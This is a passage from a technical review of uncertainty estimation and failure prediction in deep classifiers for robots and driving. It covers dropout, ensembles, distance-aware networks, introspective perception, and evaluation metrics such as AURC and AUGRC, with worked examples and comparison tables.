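Feng and colleagues trained the network on 51 classes of household objects and tested it on their own recordings of the same classes. Accuracy hardly changed, at 57.7% with dropout and 56.8% for the original ResNet50. But the average cross-entropy fell from 3.34 to 2.09, so the network was much less confident when it was wrong. Averaging also raised the chance that an object from a new class got a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one, from 0.66 to 0.78. For misclassified objects of known classes, that chance rose only from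 0.75 to 0.78.

The original ResNet50 lacked the three extra layers, so some of this gain may have come from them. A test on industrial parts was a fairer comparison because it used the same network with dropout on or off at prediction. Accuracy was 60.4% with averaging and 58.5% without. Feng and colleagues then passed the probabilities to a second program that also considered which parts belonged together in a scene. This raised accuracy to about 76% with averaging but only 69% without, probably because context is less able to correct an overconfident wrong answer. The test covered only four scenes.

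They also reversed the Oxford approach to active learning by having the network label the images it was most confident about. With averaging, it labelled about 1,600 images with 96% accuracy, while the original ResNet50 labelled about 1,000 with 93%. Training on the 1,600 images and about 900 labelled by hand gave 72.5% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the hand-labelled images alone and 72.8% for labelling all 30,000 by hand.

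Sampling can miss rare predictions, a weakness that these experiments would not reveal. If one in a thousand plausible networks would recognise a pedestrian in some window, 50 samples will include no such network about 95% of the time. A GPC's formula automatically includes this minority, which could decide whether a car stops when the cost ratio is in the thousands.

The width of the Laplace approximation also became tunable. In principle, the Gaussian narrows as the number of training examples, N, increases. Feng and colleagues treated N as adjustable and set it to 1. The resulting uncertainty may be useful, but it no longer reflects how much data the network has seen.

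A simpler method, the deep ensemble, has generally worked better. Engineers train several networks, often five, separately from different random starting weights and average their predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, attribute the method's success to the variety among the networks. Separately trained networks tend to reach quite different solutions, while dropout and most Bayesian approximations sample small variations on one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that the advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

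### Why networks grow more confident far from their data

Averaging alone does not ensure uncertainty about inputs far from the training data, as was already clear from the linear GPC. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of deep networks behaves even worse. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

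An input that moves outward in a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest class score and the next grows steadily, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. A linear SVM behaves the same way. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate networks, only means that the input has to go further to reach the same probability.

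Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident. The typical factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. The enlarged values are mostly outside the range of a real image, but when the researchers brought them back into range, both networks were still more than 95% confident about nearly all of the images.

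They also proved that networks built from the squared exponential functions used in GPCs and RBF SVMs give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the training data. The distance at which this happens can be calculated. For example, if the weights for two classes differ by 10 in total, both probabilities are between 0.45 and 0.55 at any point more than about three length scales from every training example. The proof applies to a network without a bias term, whereas the RBF SVM had one, which allowed it to remain confident far from the data.

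For ReLU networks, the researchers proposed training on noise images as well as real ones, with a penalty for confidence on the noise and on the nearby images where the network was most confident. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on its own classes. But training a classifier to be uncertain about inputs that look nothing like its training data does little to lower its confidence on new classes that resemble the old ones. On CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects photographed in a similar way, the network's average confidence was 0.76 both before and after. The Oxford classifiers had the same difficulty with the 70 km/h sign.

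### Feature collapse

Another repair puts a Gaussian process on top of the network, where it measures distance between features the network extracts from the image instead of between hand-made ones. This revives Grimmett and colleagues' worry about distance in kernel space. Training teaches the network to separate the known classes, so it can discard anything that doesn't help with that. A new object may then get almost the same features as a familiar one, and the Gaussian process will treat it as familiar. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse.

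The problem is more serious for deep networks than for the Oxford templates. The templates also discarded information, but chance and an engineer's choices determined what they lost. A deep network learns what to discard, and ordinary training does not require it to keep the differences that would reveal a new class.

The 2021 paper's method, DUE, limits how much the network can change distances between inputs. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their features must be at least a × d and at most b × d apart, for some positive constants a and b. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one keeps the features smooth enough to generalise. DUE did better than the other single-pass methods at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

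*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) describes the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The variance of this process grows with distance from the training examples in feature space. By default, SNGP then shrinks the class scores more when the variance is higher, much as a GPC divides its latent mean by √(1 + σ²). The earlier layers use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input.

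This limit also prevents collapse in a residual network, where each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. If the correction can change a distance by at most half, the block multiplies distances by between 0.5 and 1.5, so two different inputs can never end up with identical features. But over ten blocks, the bounds allow distances to shrink by a factor of up to about 1,000 or grow by a factor of up to about 58, so a new object could still end up very close to the training data.

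The guarantee also concerns pixel-by-pixel distance between images, which is a poor measure of how unfamiliar an object is. A parked car in sunlight and the same car in shadow may differ in almost every pixel, while a child standing in front of the car changes only a few. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would be more uncertain about the shadow than about the child. A network has to ignore some differences to recognise cars, and no general rule determines which are safe to ignore.

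### Where averaging and distance stand in 2026

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), the first SNGP paper, reported uncertainty estimates competitive with those of a deep ensemble, using only the computation of a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg still rank SNGP among the strongest single-network methods. Hofman, Damke and colleagues got results much less favourable to SNGP in *probly* (November 2026), a large comparison that tested 23 methods with the same software. The table gives some of their results on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

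| Method | Accuracy as the most uncertain answers are removed | Detecting similar new classes | Detecting very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

The first column of figures averages accuracy over all the fractions of answers that could be removed, so it depends on both the network's accuracy and how well the method ranks errors. The other two columns give the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. DDU, another distance-based method, measures how densely the training examples are packed around an image's features.

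Only the ensemble beat the single network in all three columns, and its clearest gain was on very different images. It took about 25 hours to train, compared with 3 for a single network. Dropout brought no worthwhile gain. SNGP did worse than the single network in every column, and again on CIFAR-10. It may have been at a disadvantage on ImageNet because the networks started from existing weights trained without its constraints, but this can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, where training started from scratch. DDU was excellent on CIFAR-10, where it slightly beat the ensemble on very different images, but on ImageNet it was poor at detecting similar classes. These results fit earlier evidence, mentioned by Gillis and Trappenberg, that such methods are sensitive to the choice of network and training.

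The variety of the models matters more than their number. Hofman and colleagues also tested sub-ensembles, whose members share their early layers and differ only in the later ones. On CIFAR-10, disagreement among the members detected unfamiliar images no better than guessing.

The Oxford group had hoped that averaging would also improve the choice of examples to label in active learning. The 2026 comparison supported this at most partly. On one of two tabular datasets, deep ensembles that chose their own examples learned more slowly than a single network given random ones. On CIFAR-10, they learned faster than a single network that chose the examples where its decision was closest, but ensembles given random examples already matched that network, so most of the gain came from the ensemble being a better predictor.

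### A Gaussian process on twelve numbers

Gaussian processes still work well in robotics when the task is narrow and the features are few. *ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2025) uses a Gaussian process to decide when a robot arm should pause. A person first guides the arm through a task, such as picking up a peg or opening a small door. The arm then repeats the movement with a camera near its gripper, while a supervisor marks situations as safe or risky.

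An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it, reduces each camera frame to 12 numbers. The system adds the current position in the movement and passes all 13 numbers to a Gaussian process trained on labels of 0 for safe and 1 for risky. Its output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the risk score is

r = μ + σ, limited to between 0 and 1

The arm pauses when r exceeds 0.5. For a familiar safe frame, μ might be 0.05 and σ 0.1, so r is 0.15. If a hand enters the view, μ might still be 0.1, but σ could rise to 0.8, raising r to 0.9.

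A GPC's prior mean gives a probability of one half, but in this system a mean of zero stands for "safe", so σ must be added to keep the arm from treating anything completely unfamiliar as safe. Trained on only a single safe run, the system would still have called everything safe, so Vanc and colleagues added an all-white and an all-black image labelled as risky. If every label is 0, the fitted prior variance presumably shrinks towards zero, and σ can then never become large.

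The system needed few examples. For each task, the researchers recorded one demonstration and between 4 and 10 further runs, and training took at most 36 seconds. With four training videos of the peg task, 92% of its decisions on 35 test runs were correct, and it caught nearly every fault. With one video, it reacted to hands but missed the faults specific to the task. An ordinary small neural network did about as well on the kinds of fault it had been trained on, but did not reliably detect hands or tangled cables.

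That contrast supports the Oxford argument, with some reservations. The rival was a single network with no measure of disagreement, so the experiment does not show whether a small ensemble would have detected the hands as well. The autoencoder also seems to have been trained on the test runs with known faults, which would inflate the results for those faults, but not for hands and cables.

The 12 numbers captured details such as the peg's rotation only roughly, and in one case the autoencoder left the peg out of its reconstruction, causing a false alarm. But with more than 16 numbers, the fitted length scales became so short that the Gaussian process was uncertain even about images much like those in training. A robot with a more varied task would need more numbers, which would make the distances less useful.

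### Judging a vision system from outside

Other researchers treated the vision system as a black box and learned from experience which images it handled badly. ALERT, a system that Zhang, Wang and others published in 2014, predicted a vision program's accuracy directly from its input. Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a small drone that navigated a forest with one forward-facing camera.

The drone's vision program estimated the depth of the scene, and a planner chose among 78 possible five-metre paths. To train the failure predictor, the researchers recorded each scene with a stereo camera as well and used it to measure what share of the 78 paths the single-camera system had correctly judged to be clear or blocked. This labelled 60,000 images without hand annotation.

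The predictor has two convolutional networks. One processes the current frame, and the other processes the apparent motion across several frames, which helps it detect the sudden rotations that disrupt depth estimation. A linear SVM turns their combined features into a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score exceeded 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down without turning until the view improved, for up to three seconds. With this system, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene.

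These flights tested the predictor and the emergency moves together. The researchers designed the moves for known problems, such as rotation and overexposure, so a drone that made them at random moments might also have flown further. Stronger evidence for the predictor comes from recorded images. When the system rejected the least reliable images first, depth errors on the rest were lower if it ranked the images with the external predictor than with the depth program's own variance. With a less accurate depth program, ranking by the program's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance. Daftry and colleagues still expected a combination of the external predictor and the program's own uncertainty to work best.

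Some of the group's colleagues at Oxford moved in the same direction. In *Learn from experience* (2017), Gurău, Rao and colleagues, including Posner, wrote that a classifier's built-in uncertainty is often wrong in practice, particularly where the classifier lacks relevant data or was never designed to be probabilistic. They cited the 2016 journal paper by Grimmett and colleagues, which shows the problem for SVMs and LogitBoost but offers GPCs as a partial remedy.

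Gurău and colleagues instead recorded how well a pedestrian detector had worked at each place along a route. If k of the n results at a place were correct, the estimated success rate has a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The car offers to drive itself only if the expected loss of driving itself is lower than that of asking the driver to take over.

For example, suppose the detector counts as failing when its success rate is below one half, and wrongly offering autonomy is ten times as bad as wrongly denying it. The car should hand over to the driver whenever the probability of failing exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. After 9 correct results out of 10, this probability is 0.006, so the car can drive. After 3 out of 4 it is 0.19, and at a new place it is 0.5, so the driver takes over in both cases. This method still averages over everything the data allow, but it uses places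 instead of features, and the 0.5 at a new place comes directly from the prior.

A second version ignored earlier visits made in very different light or weather. Over 60 km of city driving, both versions led to fewer wrong decisions about whether the car should drive itself, and taking appearance into account made the predictions more accurate. The simpler version has the advantage of warning before the car reaches a difficult place. Gurău and colleagues cite research that drivers can need up to 15 seconds to resume control, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. A classifier that becomes uncertain only when it sees a pedestrian would give its warning far too late for such a handover.

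### From introspection to prediction of errors

By the 2020s, "introspective perception" usually meant a separate model that learned where a perception system goes wrong. Rabiee and Biswas set out the general method in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023). The model learns the distribution of a perception program's errors from raw sensor data, and the robot collects its own training examples by checking whether different measurements of the same scene agree. According to the abstract of a thesis with the same title, researchers did not rely on built-in uncertainty because the usual models understate the real errors. These models assume, for instance, that the program always matches its measurements to the right objects.

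Unlike the Oxford group's introspection, this method hardly depends on the classifier's own calculation. It can work with any perception program, including one that outputs no probabilities, and its predictions can also help a robot choose its route. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, a robot estimates the chance of failure in each section of its map and updates the estimate with every image. In experiments, this cut navigation failures by more than 80% compared with planners that learned only from the failures themselves.

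The revision treats successive images as independent evidence, which may exaggerate some risks. Suppose the robot starts with a 1% chance of failure on a path, and the estimate from each of two images is 30%. The formula then gives about 95%, even if both images show the same puddle.

### What the deep methods gave up

A Gaussian process classifier's latent mean and variance can help distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, but an external predictor gives a single score for both. Daftry and colleagues could only guess from the flagged images what had caused each alert. Ensembles keep some of this information, because an engineer can separate disagreement among the members from uncertainty they share. However, networks trained in the same way may all agree on a wrong answer for an unfamiliar input.

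Engineers also lost the ability to predict how a classifier will behave far from its data. With a squared exponential kernel, a short calculation gives the distance at which the probability returns to one half. Hein and colleagues' theorem gives an equally definite result for ReLU networks, but the behaviour it establishes is undesirable. A failure predictor that is itself a deep network can have the same fault. It learns which familiar conditions cause errors, and nothing in its design ensures a high score for kinds of failure missing from its training data. The drone's predictor did flag open ground, which it had not seen before, but a few such images are weak evidence that it would reliably flag unfamiliar scenes.

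The amount of training data also changed. The Oxford detectors gave useful uncertainty estimates after training on 400 to 750 images, while Daftry and colleagues trained on 50,000. The robot arm shows that a small training set can still be enough, but only for repeated movements at a fixed workbench.

One objection is that deep features removed many of the errors that the Oxford classifiers were supposed to be uncertain about. Suppose an older detector makes 500 errors in 10,000 windows and flags 80% of them, which leaves 100 undetected. A deep network that makes 50 errors on the same windows is safer even if it flags none. The single network in the 2026 comparison also ranked its errors nearly as well as the ensemble, so ordinary training already produces a fairly useful confidence ranking.

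This reply is convincing for inputs like the training data but much weaker for unseen classes, where every answer is wrong however good the features are. One of Hein and colleagues' networks misclassified only 3.5% of house-number digits, but on photographs of animals and vehicles it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 0.73.

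## Which habits of evaluation survived, and which were lost?

Deep networks replaced the Oxford group's classifiers, but the group's testing methods would work with almost any classifier. The table lists each method beside its closest current counterpart.

| Oxford habit | Closest current practice |
|---|---|
| Compare classifiers of similar accuracy | Keep the network fixed, or combine accuracy and confidence in one score |
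| Test on an unseen class | Benchmarks of out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike the training data) |
| Plot accepted errors against an uncertainty threshold | Risk–coverage curves |
| Vary the cost ratio | Rare in failure prediction |
| Retrain many times on resampled data | A few training runs, sometimes with resampled test data |
| Compare with idealised classifiers | Compare with perfect and random rankings |
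| Publish a correction | Revise a metric or a claim in a later paper |

Today's evaluation practices do not necessarily come from Grimmett and colleagues' work at Oxford. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) cites Chow's 1957 work on rejecting doubtful cases in character recognition, but not the Oxford work.

### Errors against coverage

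Researchers now use the term selective classification when a classifier can reject its own answers. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold falls and the classifier accepts more answers.

Suppose a classifier gives five answers. The table adds them one at a time, starting with the most confident.

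| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Right | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | Right | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier accepts the top three answers. One of them is wrong, so the selective risk is 0.33 at a coverage of 0.6. The average of the selective risk column, about 0.30, is the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. The last column divides the accepted errors by all five answers instead of only the accepted ones.

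The Oxford plots contain the same information, arranged differently. At each entropy threshold, they show how many right and wrong decisions a detector would accept. Their sum gives the coverage, and the wrong decisions divided by that sum give the selective risk.

The old arrangement unfairly favoured detectors that were less confident overall, and the newer one removes this bias. In the earlier example, the cautious and the bold detector both accept 800 correct decisions and 5 errors, but at different entropy thresholds. Their risk–coverage curves therefore pass through the same point, with a coverage of 0.805 and a selective risk of 0.6%.

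But a risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences. If the five answers had confidences of 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997, 0.9996 and 0.9995, the curve would be the same, even though the classifier would be badly overconfident. The curve also combines missed objects with false alarms, which the Oxford group plotted separately.

### The simplest baseline

Most deep classifiers end with softmax, which turns a score for each class into a probability. The highest of these probabilities is the simplest measure of confidence. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, credit this baseline to Hendrycks and Gimpel. With two classes, this measure ranks answers in the same order as normalised entropy.

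Jaeger and colleagues argued that research on detecting a classifier's errors had split into four fields: misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. Researchers in each field used their own tests and rarely compared their methods with those from the other fields. Those working on out-of-distribution detection tested only on new classes, while the rest mostly tested on images from the same source as the training images.

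Out-of-distribution tests also measure whether an image is unusual, regardless of whether the classifier is wrong about it. For example, a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears may correctly label a kind of ape that was missing from its training data. A detector gets credit for flagging this image, but a user gains nothing from rejecting a correct answer.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from all four fields on the same data, including corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. No published method beat the softmax baseline across all these conditions. ConfidNet adds a second network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class. On wildlife photographs from the same source as the training data, its AURC was 0.143, worse than the baseline's 0.062.

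A method based on distance from the training data did best on some new classes. On digits left out of training, its AURC (lower is better) was 0.124, against 0.147 for the baseline with the same type of network. But on the ordinary wildlife photographs, its AURC was 0.188, against 0.086 for the baseline. So an engineer who looked only at unseen classes could choose a method that is worse at finding everyday mistakes. The Oxford group was right to run detection tests as well as its road-sign test.

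These results also support the group's habit of comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. ConfidNet was better than Monte Carlo dropout at ranking errors below correct answers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, training with dropout made the network more accurate, so there were fewer errors to find. Monte Carlo dropout's AURC was slightly lower on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.067 against ConfidNet's 0.073. Comparing rankings alone would have favoured ConfidNet, even though it let more errors through.

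Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault that resembles the gap in the Oxford SVMs' probabilities. Programs usually store probabilities in 32 bits, which rounds any value above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong then ties with an answer that has a one-in-a-trillion chance.

With a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10, this rounding occurred for about 82% of the images. The probability that an error had lower confidence than a correct answer was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. In both this case and the Oxford case, a software detail changed only the most confident answers but still altered a comparison between methods.

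### When a few images decide the ranking

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score for failure detection. Two years later, three of those four researchers joined a larger team whose paper, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), showed that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors.

The flaw arises because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of accepted answers. Few answers are accepted at low coverage, so an error near the top of the ranking raises the risk sharply. Among 1,000 answers, an error in the most confident one adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in the 500th. With generalised risk, which always divides by the total number of answers, it adds only twice as much.

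Traub and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one trained to abstain and one that used dropout. The abstaining network was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but it had a worse AURC because of a few confident mistakes among its 446 errors. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the mistakes may not reflect a flaw in the network.

They proposed the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. For a large test set it has a simple formula:

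AUGRC = (1 − q) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy and q is the probability that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one. Improving either while the other stays fixed always lowers the score. Across six data sets and 13 measures of confidence, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best methods on five of the six sets.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC isn't an obvious gain for robotics. The Oxford group cared most about confident errors, and AUGRC gives them less weight than AURC does. But AURC's extra weight doesn't depend on the harm an error would cause, so a confident confusion between two harmless objects counts as much as a confident failure to see a pedestrian.

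Generalised risk can account for such differences because an evaluator can assign a separate cost to each error. In the five-answer example, suppose the wrong answer at 0.95 is a missed pedestrian with a cost of 10, and the one at 0.60 is a false alarm with a cost of 1. The last column then becomes 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2.2. Repeating this for several costs would restore only part of the Oxford cost test, because in that test a higher cost also changed what the car did.

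AURC remains in use under another name. Hofman and colleagues' November 2026 comparison averaged accuracy over every share of answers a classifier might reject, which Traub and colleagues had pointed out is equivalent to AURC. The deep ensemble's narrow lead over a single network on that measure could therefore depend partly on a few confident errors. Its lead on very different images was found with a separate measure that doesn't have this flaw.

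### Unseen classes from the same source

Many researchers test whether a network can detect new classes by taking those classes from a second data set, such as house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz objected that this makes the task too easy, because a network can pick up differences between the data sets themselves. They instead used a trained network to group ImageNet's 1,000 classes by visual similarity, then took 266 classes for training from one side of the broadest division and 266 unseen classes from the other.

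The Oxford road-sign test had already avoided this problem, since all seven signs came from one benchmark. It was also harder in another respect, because the unseen 70 km/h sign closely resembled a sign from training, whereas Belghazi and Lopez-Paz chose their unseen classes from the opposite side of the broadest visual division.

They set each classifier's threshold so that it would flag 5% of familiar images, then measured the share of images from unseen classes that it flagged. This test, which is missing from the Oxford results, distinguishes a classifier that is more uncertain about new classes from one that is uncertain about everything. It would also have shown whether LogitBoost's tiny entropies were still higher on the new signs than on the old ones.

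In the reported results, ensembles did best, along with a single network trained to make predictions for several images at once. At test time, this network receives several copies of the same image and averages its predictions. Spectral normalisation, which distance-aware networks use to separate new objects from familiar ones, did not significantly improve detection of new classes.

### Fewer repetitions, better ideals

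The Oxford group retrained its road-sign classifiers forty times, whereas Jaeger and colleagues usually trained each network five times, and only twice on one large data set. Computing time is the likely reason. Forty repetitions would take about 120 hours for a single network and 1,000 for an ensemble, based on the training times in Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet comparison.

Traub and colleagues also resampled each test set 500 times, which takes little computation because it needs no new training. This shows how much a ranking depends on the choice of test images, but gives little indication of how much it would change with new training data. They treated the 500 resampled sets as separate observations in their significance tests. Drawing more sets would make even a tiny difference significant, so these tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

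Researchers can now compare classifiers with ideal ones more exactly. For a classifier with accuracy a, the AUGRC is ½(1 − a)² if the ranking is perfect and ½(1 − a) if it is random. Both simulated classifiers in the Oxford corrigendum are wrong 25% of the time. The uniform one ranks its errors at random, so it would score 0.125, while a perfect ranking with the same accuracy would score 0.031.

If, as before, the corrigendum's "optimal" classifier guesses at random on half its answers and is always right on the rest, it would score 0.0625. This is twice the lowest possible value, because a classifier that is guessing at random can't distinguish its correct guesses from its incorrect ones.

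### Classifiers that reject their own answers

The Oxford group's argument that a robot should act on its uncertainty is now part of software engineering for critical systems. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues treat a classifier as an unreliable component and add checks that can reject its answers. The rest of the system then handles the rejection. A car might brake and a train might stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying safely without the answer.

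The work began with three designs. One checks the input for anything unusual, another rejects answers with a probability below 0.8, and a "safety wrapper" does both. The unfamiliar data came from types of attack or fault left out of training and from altered test images. The table shows the results for a random forest in a safety wrapper, using the better of two input checks.

| Task | Errors before | Errors after | Answers rejected | Rejections per error removed |
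|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 2.3 |
| Air and oil leaks | 12.6% | almost 0% | 12.6% | 1.0 |
| Software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 1.9 |

Khokhar and colleagues report the share of rejections that were really errors, and the last column is its reciprocal. This is also the break-even cost ratio, so on network attacks the wrapper is worthwhile if an error is more than 2.3 times as bad as a rejection. The results therefore contain some information about costs, although the researchers assigned none.

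The effect of the fixed threshold of 0.8 varied greatly between classifiers. On network attacks, it rejected 62% of the answers from logistic regression, a simple linear method, but only 0.1% of those from the random forest. A decision tree always gave its answer a probability of 1, so the output check never rejected anything. Khokhar and colleagues chose 0.8 after looking at the results and concluded that each classifier needs its own threshold. An Oxford-style plot of accepted errors against uncertainty would have shown this directly.

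The near-perfect result on leaks also warrants some caution. Both input checks used methods that normally learn from labelled examples. If those examples included the faults left out of the main classifier's training, the checks had already learned from faults that were new to the classifier.

Khokhar and colleagues also tested several ways of combining these designs. One was stacking, which trains another classifier on the answers and rejections of several others. It went beyond rejection and corrected some errors, having learned that a rejection usually meant a fault. This works well when all unfamiliar data come from faults, as in these tests, but a machine entering a new, harmless operating state would probably set off a false alarm.

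### Costs and decisions in eight papers

The table compares eight papers on failure prediction and uncertainty, four of them about robots or driving. "None" means the paper's main tests don't use the habit.

| Paper | Unfamiliar inputs | Thresholds | Costs of errors | Decision tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daftry and colleagues, 2016 | A few images of open ground | All, and 0.5 in flight | None | Drone moves to a better view |
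| Gurău and colleagues, 2017 | Changed light and weather | Set by expected loss | Wrongly offering or denying autonomy | Car drives or hands over |
| Feng and colleagues, 2022 | New object classes | All | None | Robot labels its own images |
| Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021 | 266 unseen classes | All, and one fixed | None | None |
| Traub and colleagues, 2024 | New classes, altered images | All | None | None |
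| Vanc and colleagues, 2025 | Hands, tangled cables | Fixed at 0.5 | None | Robot arm pauses |
| Khokhar and colleagues, 2025 | Left-out faults, altered images | Fixed at 0.8 | None | None |
| Hofman and colleagues, 2026 | New classes | All | None | Program picks examples to label |

Every row of the table includes unfamiliar inputs, so the habit of testing on them has survived. Tests of decisions have survived too, mainly in robotics, where they now go further than the Oxford group's. That group only calculated what a car would have done, using recorded images, whereas Daftry and colleagues flew a real drone through a forest.

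The habit of weighing errors by their consequences has largely disappeared. Only Gurău and colleagues based the decision on expected loss, and they were working at Oxford with a member of the original group. Eight papers are too few to show how common a habit is across the field, but Jaeger and colleagues also complained that researchers often neglect the final choice of a threshold.

A decision threshold chosen without considering how bad each kind of error is still weights them implicitly. If a failure score is a calibrated probability, a threshold of 0.5 is right only when a missed failure is exactly as bad as a needless precaution. That assumption seems wrong for a drone among trees, where a missed failure may mean a crash and a precaution takes about three seconds. Vanc and colleagues' risk score partly corrects for this equal weighting because it rises in unfamiliar situations.

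Traub and colleagues give a reasonable defence of scores that leave out the costs of errors. They argue that developing a general method calls for a score that covers all thresholds, while preparing one for a particular application calls for a specific threshold. The designer of a general benchmark can't know how serious a missed object will be for every future user. But a roboticist who knows the task can at least try a plausible range of costs, as Flores and colleagues recommend for classifiers in general.

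### Corrections and citations

Researchers still revise their claims, though often without a formal notice. Traub and colleagues openly replaced the score that several of them had recommended in 2022. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues stated in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a shorter forerunner of the 2025 work on rejection, that adding rejection could never raise a classifier's accuracy. The 2025 version says that rejection usually lowers accuracy, but reports that stacking raised it.

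The Oxford corrigendum is easy to miss. The Technical University of Munich's record still has the uncorrected abstract and shows 34 citations of Grimmett and colleagues. But the Oxford Robotics Institute's list of Triebel's publications, *Rudolph Triebel*, includes the corrigendum in the reference entry that readers can copy, so the notice can pass into other papers.

Blair and colleagues' 2014 paper and Berczi and colleagues' 2015 paper appeared too early to mention a correction. The 2016 journal paper cites Berczi and colleagues as confirming that GPCs are more introspective than SVMs, although it shares an author with their paper.

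Gurău and colleagues cite the journal paper without the corrigendum. The omission doesn't affect their claim about built-in uncertainty, which relies on entropy results that the corrigendum left unchanged. But a researcher who cited the paper as evidence of better decisions would be relying on a conclusion the group has withdrawn. Even in a copy with the corrigendum attached, the original claim is in the abstract on the first page, and the correction begins after page 19.
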